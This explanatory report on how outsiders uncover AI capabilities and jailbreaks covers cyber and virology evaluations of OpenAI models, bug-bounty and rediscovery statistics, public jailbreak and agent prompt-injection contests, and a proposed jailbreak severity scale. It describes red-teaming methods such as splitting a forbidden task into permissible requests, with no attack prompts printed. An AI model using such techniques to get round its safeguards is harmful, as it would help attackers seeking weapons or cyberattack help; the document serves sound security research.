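OpenAI also judged in April 2025 that o3 fell below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, the level at which its rules require a formal report on safeguards. Pattern Labs, a security firm that tested the model, concluded that o3 would give a moderately skilled attacker only limited help. The next month, a security researcher used o3 to find a previously unknown vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) reports that this required only the ordinary API, with no agent software or tools.

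The vulnerability is in code that shares files over a network. One connection can free memory while another is still using it, so finding the bug requires reasoning about several connections at once. According to the account that Willison (2025) reproduces in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan knew of no earlier public report of a language model finding this kind of vulnerability. But Heelan was already examining this code and could tell a real bug from a false alarm, so the discovery shows what o3 could do for an expert. That is compatible with Pattern Labs' judgement about moderately skilled attackers.

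The evidence against OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5 is stronger. In August 2025 OpenAI reported that the model performed about as well as o3 in simulated attacks on computer networks and completed none of them without help. A smaller version of GPT-5 outscored the main one, which should have raised doubts about the test. OpenAI thought the likely reason was that the main version typically ended its runs sooner.

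XBOW sells agent software that looks for vulnerabilities in its customers' systems. De Moor and Ziegler (2025), in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance*, report that this software passed 79% of the company's internal tests with GPT-5, up from 55% with a combination of Anthropic and Google models. In a short run against real websites whose owners had invited such testing, it broke into nearly twice as many with GPT-5 as with the earlier models.

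The "doubling" in the title compares GPT-5 with other companies' models inside XBOW's software, so it doesn't measure how much the software added to GPT-5. De Moor and Ziegler's remark about o3 is more revealing, because they say they had got little benefit from it in the same software, although o3 and GPT-5 scored about the same in OpenAI's tests. However, they give no figures for o3, and XBOW sells agent software, so it has an interest in showing how much such software matters.

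Reworr, Petrov and Volkov of Palisade Research, which has no such product, reached a similar conclusion by simpler means in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025). They entered GPT-5 in three live hacking contests whose puzzles were new, so it could not have memorised the answers. They mostly pasted each puzzle into ChatGPT with a few sentences of instruction and returned any error messages. In the hardest contest, GPT-5 came 25th of the 368 teams that solved anything. For the puzzles they describe in detail, they used GPT-5 Pro, a version that spends more computing time on each answer, and they acknowledge that AI could not yet carry out a complete attack without human guidance. Still, any ChatGPT subscriber could have done much the same, so XBOW's specialised tools probably do not explain the whole gap.

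OpenAI's position changed over the following months. Its *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) reported in December that scores on contest tasks had risen from 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for a model released in November. The company began planning for new models to reach the High level, and first applied that classification, as a precaution, when it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. In March, OpenAI extended the corresponding safeguards to a general-purpose model, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The company based its December warning on its own newer models, so the outside results for GPT-5 may have had little influence on it.

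By spring 2026 evaluators had trouble finding the limits of the best models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had unveiled a month earlier, promising defenders a head start, did so in 3 of 10. A difference of one run in ten is too small to show which model is more capable. AISI's narrower tasks didn't show this either, because both models almost always completed the longest ones, even with the small token budget.

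Cheaper models have since improved too. ThreatCluster's *Rise of Mid-Tier AI Models Enhances Hacking Capabilities* (2026), which summarizes XBOW's later research, names GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai as one of them and notes that their low price lets users run them more often.

### Virology and the choice of comparison

In April 2025, researchers from two non-profits, SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, published a test of practical virology. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on questions matched to their fields. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents listed the study, and the OECD's *AI Outperforms Virologists, Raising Bioweapon Concerns* (2025) cites the concern that such help could be misused to develop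 biological weapons. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) then ran 27 models from several developers through eight biology tests, ten times each. On the text-only virology questions, the best score had more than quadrupled since late 2022.

OpenAI's own tests had already found this ability. Before releasing o3, it tested models on 350 multiple-choice virology questions from SecureBio, and all of them, including the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. It concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and said it was increasing its investment in safeguards. By August OpenAI was treating GPT-5 as High in biology. The outside study mainly added a comparison with named specialities that the public could understand, which made OpenAI's phrase "on the cusp" look cautious.

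Another test in the same system card gave a less alarming result. OpenAI asked how to correct 108 published laboratory procedures to which serious errors had been added. Nineteen scientists with doctorates and laboratory experience had a median score of 42%, and their consensus answers scored 54%. The only version of o3 that beat the median had web access and did not refuse questions, and no version beat the consensus. Whether o3 outperformed experts therefore depended on which laboratory questions the testers asked.

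Comparing models with expert virologists also doesn't test the main fear, which is that a model could help someone with no training. To test that, researchers would need to compare novices who use a model with novices who have only books and a search engine. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) covers a Wall Street Journal investigation into such requests from the summer of 2025. Specialists apparently checked ChatGPT's answers for accuracy and usefulness. Pearl concluded that reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models. That is a journalist's judgement and no substitute for a controlled trial, but it shows why a trial would have to include books for comparison.

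The OpenAI rules that applied to o3 had categories for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself, but none for persuasion. Someone who found a model to be unusually persuasive would have had no threshold under those rules for judging the finding.

### Open-weight models

Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model much more thoroughly than a hosted one. With a hosted model, a refusal may hide an ability, the developer may change the model between two trials, and the developer may suspend the researcher's account before the work is finished. A downloaded copy doesn't change, and researchers can fine-tune it, connect it to any agent software and run it for as long as their budget allows. Years later, other researchers can repeat the experiment on an identical copy or try methods that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

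This freedom makes underestimating a model's capabilities more serious. The developer can't recall the weights, so its assessment before release has to account for modifications and tools that other people develop later. Reworr and colleagues recommend restricting open-weight releases for this reason. However, their experiment used a hosted model, and such restrictions would also prevent many independent researchers from examining the weights.

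Discoveries in hosted models can serve as a warning about open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw after release. In Luo and colleagues' photograph test, Meta's open-weight Llama 4 Maverick precisely located 7.5% of the pictures, barely more than the untrained workers and less than half as many as GPT-5. But if the best open-weight models are less than a year behind hosted ones, as Bengio and colleagues estimate, an ability found in a hosted model may soon appear in an open-weight one. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites researchers who say that China's adoption of open weights is narrowing its gap with the United States.

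Fine-tuning also makes a finding harder to interpret. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes behaviour already within a model's reach more likely from training that extends that reach. Training on good enough examples can extend it by teaching skills the model would not have shown by itself. If a researcher trains an open-weight model on specialist chemistry data and it then solves problems it used to fail, the developer may have underestimated the model, or the researcher may have taught it something new. Training a weaker model on the same data would help show which happened. If the weaker model improves just as much, the data probably supplied the ability, and withholding the stronger model would have done little to keep that ability from anyone who had the data.

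## What many independent searchers add

The people who found unexpected abilities in o3 and GPT-5 included ChatGPT users playing with photographs, an expert on the Linux kernel and a research group that entered hacking contests. OpenAI could hardly have hired a team with that mix. The usual argument for letting outsiders search is that a complex product has more flaws than any one team will find, and people with different knowledge and methods tend to find different flaws. Adding searchers should therefore turn up flaws that the developer's staff have missed. Programmers know a more optimistic version from the software developer Eric Raymond, who wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". Software companies have kept bug records long enough to test the argument. The evidence from AI is newer and more limited, and much of it comes from contests.

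### Bug bounties and the size of the crowd

Software has many flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code, and 10 to 100 times fewer after thorough review. At those rates, a thoroughly reviewed program of ten million lines would still contain 300 to 20,000 bugs, though only some would be security vulnerabilities.

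The company's own staff find many of these flaws but miss some serious ones. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) describes a 2013 study that compared bounties with salaried security staff for the Firefox and Chrome browsers. Staff reported most of the vulnerabilities, but by 2012 outsiders were reporting more of the critical ones in Chrome.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, used the dates and amounts of rewards from 35 public HackerOne programmes up to February 2016 to measure how the number of bugs found grows with the number of researchers. The number of bugs found in a programme grew roughly as the number of researchers raised to the power 1.10, so twice as many researchers find about 2.14 times as many bugs. An exponent well below 1 would suggest that newcomers mostly repeat what others have done.

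This comparison is between programmes, so it can't show what would happen if one company doubled its own number of researchers. Companies that are well known or pay well receive more reports, and a product full of easy bugs may attract more researchers. An extra researcher probably contributes less than the exponent suggests.

A researcher's expected payoff from a single programme falls quickly as they find more bugs. Later bugs pay more, but the researcher becomes much less likely to find them. Maillart and colleagues estimate that the cumulative reward grows as k^1.40, where k is the number of bugs the researcher has found in the programme, while the probability of getting that far falls as k^−1.85. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff that falls as k^−0.45. At the tenth bug, it is about a third of its value at the first. For someone who moves between programmes, the expected payoff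 rises slightly, as k^0.19. Researchers do move to new programmes. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new programme that opened in a given month reduced the number of reports to every existing one by about one.

Programmes also slow down as they age. Discoveries fell as 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch, so there were about 40% as many in week 50 as in week 5. Maillart and colleagues conclude that researchers complement one another, because each has particular skills and habits that eventually stop producing new bugs. They advise companies to recruit newcomers rather than try to keep researchers who have already done well. The same advice would suit an AI developer whose red team has tested several models in a row.

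### When two people find the same flaw

If a researcher finds a serious flaw and tells nobody, users are safe only until someone hostile finds it too. The developer needs to know at once if others will soon find the flaw, but silence does users much less harm if nobody else would have found it for ten years. Whenever a US government agency finds a flaw it could use for spying, the government has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell the vendor. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose.

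Two studies published in 2017 give conflicting rates for how often separate parties find the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group that developed them between 2002 and 2016, and checked which of the underlying flaws other people later found and made public. Herr and colleagues used 2,679 reports of mostly high-severity vulnerabilities in four software projects, and counted how many a second, independent party also reported.

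| Source | Flaws studied | Share found again |
|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploits, over 90 days | 0.87% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploits, over a year | 5.76% |
| Ablon and Bogart | Private exploits, over 14 years | 40% |
| Herr and colleagues | OpenSSL (encryption software) | 3.5% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome | 10.8% |
| Herr and colleagues | Firefox | 14.0% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android | 21.9% |

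Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. The private group looked for flaws that its customers could use in secret, often by different methods from those of people who report bugs to vendors. Its exploits had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years. Herr and colleagues counted any case in which two parties reported the same flaw, even when one of them was Google's own automated testing system. Their first version also counted some cases in which that system had reported the same flaw more than once. Correcting such errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

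Both methods miss people who find a flaw and keep quiet, such as criminals or a foreign intelligence service. Herr and colleagues also miss rediscoveries made after a patch is public, since people then have little reason to report them. Some of their records are also incomplete. Two groups independently found Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one. The true rates are therefore probably higher than either study found. The higher figures are the better guide for flaws that outsiders report to developers, because they are based on such reports.

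Low rates of rediscovery can still add up to a substantial risk. Someone who keeps 50 flaws secret for a year can expect others to publish about three of them at Ablon and Bogart's rate, and to find between five and eleven at the rates for Chrome and Android. Even at the lowest rate, there is a 95% chance that at least one becomes public, if the discoveries are independent. More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, although patches cut off later ones.

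These numbers support the idea that searchers find different things, since even for Android nearly four-fifths of the flaws had only one reporter. But they also weaken the case for fixing each flaw. If two searchers rarely find the same flaw, an attacker probably wasn't about to find the one a researcher has just reported, and may well have a different one. Ablon and Bogart acknowledge that where flaws are plentiful, disclosing one may give users only modest protection. Rescorla had already argued in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) that finding and patching vulnerabilities had little long-term benefit.

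That pessimism may be wrong if the supply of undiscovered vulnerabilities runs down. Ozment examined OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers prioritize security, and found evidence that people were discovering its vulnerabilities more slowly over time. That is encouraging for software that changes slowly. AI developers replace their models every few months, so they may never benefit from a long clean-up unless the safeguards carry over from one model to the next.

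The rates may also be out of date, because both studies are from 2017, before AI models could find serious vulnerabilities. Herr and colleagues note that a widely available testing tool can lead different people to the same flaw. Searchers who rely on the same few AI models will probably find the same flaws more often than researchers did in 2017, which would make keeping a flaw secret riskier and each additional searcher less useful.

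### Estimating how many flaws remain

The overlap between two searches also gives an estimate of how many flaws nobody has found. Suppose one team finds 20 flaws in a product, a second team finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second team has found 5 of the first team's 20, or a quarter. If it found the same fraction of all the flaws, its 15 are a quarter of the total, so the total is 60. In general, the estimated total is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 5. Together the teams have found 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different flaws, so an estimated 30 remain.

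With so few shared flaws, the estimate depends heavily on luck. If the teams had happened to share 3, it would be 100, and if they had shared 8, it would be about 38. A more serious problem is that the calculation treats every flaw as equally easy to find. Suppose a product has 10 easy flaws, which both teams find, and 100 hard ones, of which each team finds 10 at random. Each team then has 20 flaws, and on average they share 11, the 10 easy ones and one hard one. The formula gives 20 × 20 / 11, or about 36 flaws in total. The teams have found 29 between them, so the formula implies that only about 7 remain, when 81 actually do.

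Flaws that are easy to find inflate the overlap between teams, which makes the estimate too low. Real flaws do vary in how often they are found by more than one person. Herr and colleagues report that on Bugcrowd, another bounty platform, 16.9% of the most severe flaws had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% of those in the next tier. Teams that use the same tools or read each other's work also overlap more, which again lowers the estimate. If the teams divide the product between them, they share too few flaws and the estimate is too high. In most real searches the estimate is more likely to be too low, so it is best read as a minimum.

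A software vulnerability usually has a location in the code, so researchers can match two reports of it. Google's staff found that differently worded jailbreaks are much harder to match. Without an agreed way to match them, nobody can calculate the overlap between the two lists, which is needed for a sound rediscovery rate or estimate of how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered.

Even a simple count of jailbreaks depends heavily on the search method. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, compares random and expert-guided searches for jailbreaks in leading models. It counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. In the two models that proved susceptible, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as the random search. Counts can also change differently across areas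 of misuse from one version of a model to the next. xAI's Grok 4.5 had none of the universal biology jailbreaks that the expert-guided search had found in Grok 4.3, but it had as many or more in every other area. A more useful measure is therefore how much work an attacker must do to find the first universal jailbreak.

### Anthropic's 2025 challenge and the Gray Swan contests

Contests give some idea of that work because many people attack the same target under the same rules. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by new classifiers. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes eight levels, each of which required participants to get the model to answer a question related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $20,000 to the first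 participant to pass every level with a single universal jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first to pass them all with different jailbreaks.

Over eight days, 339 participants had more than 300,000 chats with the model, an average of nearly 900 each. Four teams passed all eight levels and shared $55,000. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a technique that HackerOne calls borderline universal, and two used several separate jailbreaks.

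The result is good evidence for using many testers. If only one participant found the universal jailbreak, a random group of ten participants would have had about a 3% chance of including that person. Companies don't choose testers at random, and ten experts might have done much better, but the company would have to know in advance which experts to pick. HackerOne, which organises such events commercially, says the participants' successes showed Anthropic where to re-examine its defences.

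Some of the best searchers have no obvious qualifications. Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, has run a public contest platform called Arena since September 2024, and its most successful early participant was a lawyer from Melbourne. According to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), participants in the first competition jailbroke models from every developer. They often jailbroke open models from Chinese companies within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours of attempts, but skilled participants could usually jailbreak them within about a day.

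Gray Swan relaunched the platform in October 2026 with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Participants tried to hijack AI agents through prompt injection. The company also runs private contests for developers. Vetted participants in these contests sign secrecy agreements and sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents takes much more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The community's chat channel still has about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson said the community would be shrinking if the company hadn't worked to keep it engaged. The new platform has beginners' challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could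 still become fairly competent without years of practice. If Maillart and colleagues are right that each searcher soon runs out of new finds, this recruitment matters more than the headline prize, and a large membership helps little unless new people enter the contests.

### Hours of work per universal jailbreak

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) have found vulnerabilities in every system they have tested, but finding them has become harder. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, compares two models released six months apart and finds that jailbreaking the second took 40 times as much expert effort. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the institute, reports a similar increase, from 10 minutes to 7 hours.

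The improvement is uneven. Davies reports that getting help with biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. A model's capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance to jailbreaking, which suggests that the longer times come from deliberate work on safeguards.

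Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes bounty programmes against a series of the company's own classifiers. Participants again had to extract answers to eight questions about weapons. A jailbreak counted as universal if it drew answers to all eight with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. Participants found four universal jailbreaks against the older defence, at an average of 27 hours each. They found one against a redesigned version, after 100 hours, and none in an estimated 1,736 hours against the version built for everyday use.

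The 27 and 100 hours are what successful participants said they had spent, and they exclude the time of everyone who tried and failed. The 1,736 hours are Anthropic's estimate, based on its logs, of the total for all participants. The three figures therefore don't show a steady increase. Estimating how much effort an attack would take requires the total effort per success, including the time spent by those who failed.

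Published results for the 2026 models differ by tester. AISI, which had privileged access, often needed only hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 before release. In July, FAR.AI tested the released model from outside and estimated the cost of an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 below an estimated $14,000, and a more than hundredfold difference in cost across the four models tested. The $14,000 is only a lower bound because FAR.AI didn't establish what a successful attack would cost. That amount would be a real obstacle for a bored teenager, but a criminal gang or a government could easily afford it.

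### What a contest without a winner proves

When nobody wins, the total hours spent searching limit how easy the task could have been. If each hour of work has the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak, a search that finds none in 1,736 hours is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of one every 580 hours or so. At that rate, a thousand people who each spent four hours on the same model would find about seven on average. The bounty programme on Fable 5 had no winner in 1,000 hours, so the corresponding limit is about one every 330 hours.

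Cunningham and colleagues report four universal jailbreaks in about 695,000 attempts against the older classifiers, and none in about 198,000 attempts against the version for everyday use. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 universal jailbreaks on average, and none about a third of the time, so finding none is weak evidence of improvement on its own. The near misses are somewhat stronger evidence. Participants found 13 jailbreaks of the older system that answered at least six of the eight questions. At that rate, they would have found nearly four against the new one, but they found one. If the new version were no better, a result that low would happen about 12% of the time. Even this comparison is rough, because it counts an attempt by a newcomer the same as one by an expert.

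The searchers' skill matters a great deal, as Cunningham and colleagues show in a footnote. Between the redesigned version and the one for everyday use, Anthropic tested another system, on which participants in the bounty programme made about 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the programme then found several, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Anyone who had relied on the programme alone would have thought the system safer than it was. Because the results depend on who takes part, a report that gives the hours spent without describing the participants is incomplete.

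The rules further limit what the contest's result shows. A developer learns nothing about ransomware from eight fixed questions about weapons, and a jailbreak that gets the model to answer seven of them may be all that a particular attacker needs. The organiser also hears only from people who want the prize. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak may keep it for private use or sell it elsewhere, and the contest could still end without a winner.

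## How the severity of a jailbreak is judged

A developer that invites jailbreak reports may receive far more than its engineers can handle at once. A severity score helps them decide what to fix first, and lets the developer and a government describe a finding in the same terms. Developers and governments had no such scale in June 2026. Two weeks after the suspension of Fable 5, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the severity of the jailbreak that led to it was still contested.

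The need for one is unlikely to go away. That same month, according to Resilient Cyber, Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

### Why the software score fits badly

CVSS, the standard severity score for software flaws, combines how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw with how much damage the attack does to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Ease of exploitation depends on whether the attacker can reach the flaw over a network, how complex the attack is, and whether the attacker needs an account or a victim's help. Scores of 9 or more out of 10 count as critical.

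CVSS gives a score of zero to any flaw that doesn't damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, however easy the flaw is to exploit. A jailbreak that gets a chat model to write ransomware leaves the developer's own servers unharmed, so on a strict reading it scores zero. Scorers could instead count the damage to the ransomware's victims, but then almost any jailbreak that produced ransomware would score high, even if the code was already free to download, because CVSS doesn't measure what the attacker could have done without the jailbreak. It also rates attack complexity only as low or high, though a jailbreak may work anywhere from every time to once in a thousand attempts.

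CVSS has problems even with ordinary software. Resilient Cyber cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random. The score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected machine is exposed to the internet. A second system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), therefore estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days. The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision procedure that considers more context.

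An EPSS for jailbreaks would be hard to build because it would need records of attacks on many models. Each developer sees only the traffic to its own models, and nobody sees all the use of an open-weight model.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

On 30 June 2026 Anthropic outlined a scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, citing the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) as a precedent. It was drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use its strongest models for cyber defence. A fuller draft, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), followed in early July. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on four axes.

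| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
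| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The hospital engineer's jailbreak from the opening example shows how the axes work. It got the model to write attack code that an older, freely available model couldn't, so its capability gain is probably above zero, though she would also have to try newer models and ordinary hacking tools to confirm this. Its breadth is low because it worked on only one of six other tasks. It succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, and at that rate an attacker who tries twice has a 91% chance of at least one success. That suggests a fairly high score for ease of weaponization, unless turning the code into an attack takes a lot more work.

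Anthropic considers hacking skill under capability gain, where output that helps experts counts for more than output that helps only novices, and considers skill at prompting language models separately, under ease of weaponization. A jailbreak could produce output that is valuable to a professional attacker but still take an unusually good prompter to reproduce.

Scorers add the four numbers and convert the total into one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. For example, it assigns CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, and CJS-0 to a harmless demonstration of a database attack of the kind found in common tutorials (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

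Two rules modify the sum. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is always CJS-0, even if it is public and works on everything. Otherwise, the calculated level is a minimum, which scorers may raise but not lower. Anthropic lists some reasons for raising it: a single output may be dangerous enough, the developer may have no way to fix the problem soon, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with another unfixed one.

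None of the axes covers whether anyone is already using the jailbreak. Yet in June, Anthropic's example of the most severe class was a jailbreak being used to devastating effect against power grids or banks. The company promised to begin deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed such a case. Under the July draft, active use could affect the level only if a scorer decided to raise it. CVSS has the same gap, and the drafters could have added active use as a separate entry beside the score.

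### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

In all three versions of Anthropic's Log4Shell example, a jailbroken model finds the same logging flaw. The present-day version is rated CJS-0 because the capability gain is zero, which ends the scoring. The other two are set in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, and both receive a more severe rating.

The 2021 case also shows why scorers need to be able to raise a level. A technique that found only Log4Shell, one of the worst software flaws on record, would score zero for breadth, which would lower its total. Anthropic's reasons for raising a level include a new, hard-to-find critical vulnerability in widely deployed software, even if the technique that found it is narrow or unreliable.

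Log4Shell is still as dangerous to an unprotected server as it ever was. An analysis by Rapid7, a security company, lists its CVSS score as 10, and IBM's *What is Log4Shell?* cites a CISA finding that it remains among the most commonly exploited vulnerabilities. This doesn't conflict with the CJS score, because CVSS rates the flaw, while CJS rates what the jailbreak adds. Log4Shell is a serious risk to a hospital that never updated its software, but a jailbreak that can find the flaw adds very little to that risk.

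The example covers only finding the flaw. According to Mitchell, a technique can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attack requires. An AI agent that broke into thousands of unpatched servers without supervision might therefore score above zero, even though it used a well-known flaw.

### A baseline that moves

Measuring against existing tools means a score can fall while the danger grows. Suppose only one hosted model can find a kind of vulnerability, and a researcher finds a jailbreak that unlocks this ability. A year later, an open-weight model can do the same without a jailbreak. The jailbreak now scores zero, though many more attackers have the ability.

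For triage, zero is the right score, because fixing the jailbreak would no longer keep the ability from anyone. But a government that watched only CJS scores might conclude that the threat was shrinking. The scale doesn't measure how much attackers can do in total, so governments need separate tests of the best freely available models.

Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, has some evidence on what attackers can get without a jailbreak. Its *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results for 1,849 prompts that asked for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model broke the testers' rules on 44% of them. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%. These rates measure how often a model gives a forbidden answer, not how much the answer helps an attacker. To set the baseline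 for capability gain, a tester would also have to compare the quality of the answers.

The comparison also becomes circular if it includes other jailbroken models. Suppose two companies' models can both write a dangerous exploit, but only after a jailbreak. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks score zero and neither company has a reason to act first. Anthropic's draft refers to widely available tools and models but doesn't settle this case. The simplest solution would be to count only what a rival model does with its safeguards working. There might be a fair exception when a jailbreak of the rival model is already public and no fix is expected.

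### Developers as scorers

Resilient Cyber's main worry is governance. If the companies whose models are being assessed own the scale, it will face the same doubts as a vulnerability score maintained by software vendors. The newsletter would prefer to move the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards. The article discloses that its author is a founding member of OWASP's own scoring project, but the objection is still reasonable.

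Developers have information that outsiders lack, because they can run the same request on a version of the model without safeguards and search their logs for other people using the technique. The rule against lowering a calculated level also limits how far a company can play down a finding. But the rule applies only after the company has scored the axes, and choosing the baseline for capability gain requires the most judgement. A company could still get a low score without breaking the rule if it can justify a zero on that axis.

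Anthropic's later testing shows how much can depend on that choice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how Trajectory Labs, a contracted testing company, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1. The testers found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that one was work its policy permits, and that in the other ten the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that were each permissible. Six of those ten produced no working exploit. In the other four, the testers obtained a working exploit only by using a less capable model for critical steps.

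Anthropic gave none of these results a CJS level. The level would depend on whether the weaker model could have done the whole job alone. Anthropic wrote that it expected less capable models to produce comparable results unaided, but reported no test of this. If the expectation is correct, capability gain is zero and the four exploits are CJS-0. If not, Fable 5.1 contributed something to a working attack, and the level also depends on the other three axes. Testers could find out by giving the weaker model the same tasks and the same number of hours.

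A developer also decides what its safeguards should block. Anthropic tried to stop Fable 5 from finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find, but Fable 5.1 lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. The same output could therefore have counted as the result of a jailbreak in July and as ordinary use in September. Anthropic may have good reasons for the change, since defenders also need to find vulnerabilities, but it means that scores for different models aren't directly comparable.

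### Adding the axes

Each point adds the same amount to the total, whichever axis it is on. A technique that greatly helps expert attackers but takes months to discover could therefore get the same total as one that helps them only slightly but is widely shared on social media. A developer might reasonably want to handle these differently, perhaps by retraining the model to address the first and putting a quick block on the second the same afternoon.

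Adding the scores is easier to defend if they are logarithmic, and Anthropic describes the levels as logarithmic "in spirit". Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. If each point stood for a threefold increase in risk, two extra points on breadth and one on discoverability would make a jailbreak 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as serious. Multiplying makes some sense because a jailbreak that works on three times as many tasks and reaches three times as many attackers could plausibly do nine times the harm.

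Capability gain needs its own rule because the scores are added. If they were multiplied, a zero for capability gain would cancel the other scores, but in a sum it leaves them unchanged. The stopping rule makes a zero cancel them anyway. Anthropic gives no evidence that a point means the same increase on every axis, and such evidence would be hard to collect before there are records of jailbreaks that people have used in real attacks. Until then, a report that gives all four scores is more useful than one that gives only the level.

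Discoverability causes the most awkward results, because the same technique scores lower while a researcher keeps it secret than after publication. This is correct if severity means the present danger to the public, since fewer attackers have a secret technique. But it gives researchers who want a quick response a reason to threaten publication. It also lets a developer lower a score by persuading the reporter to keep quiet.

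The draft is inconsistent about techniques that are both easy to find and secret. It gives full marks for discoverability to a technique so easy that it might as well be public, but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. The hospital engineer's jailbreak might meet both descriptions, since she found it by chance one evening and told only the developer. Her silence doesn't stop someone else from wording a request in the same odd way. Herr and colleagues showed that separate finders sometimes report the same software flaw, even though such flaws usually take skill to find. Scoring should therefore start from how hard a technique is to find, and confidentiality should lower the score only when others are unlikely to find the technique soon.

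### Other schemes, and the gap in biology

Two months after publishing the draft, Anthropic set out the same four axes in the Fable 5.1 system card. It said it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. Other organisations rate findings in their own ways. In November, Oathout and colleagues recommended scoring the user's request and the model's response separately, then judging seriousness from the two together. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. CJS doesn't cover such refusals because it rates only jailbreaks.

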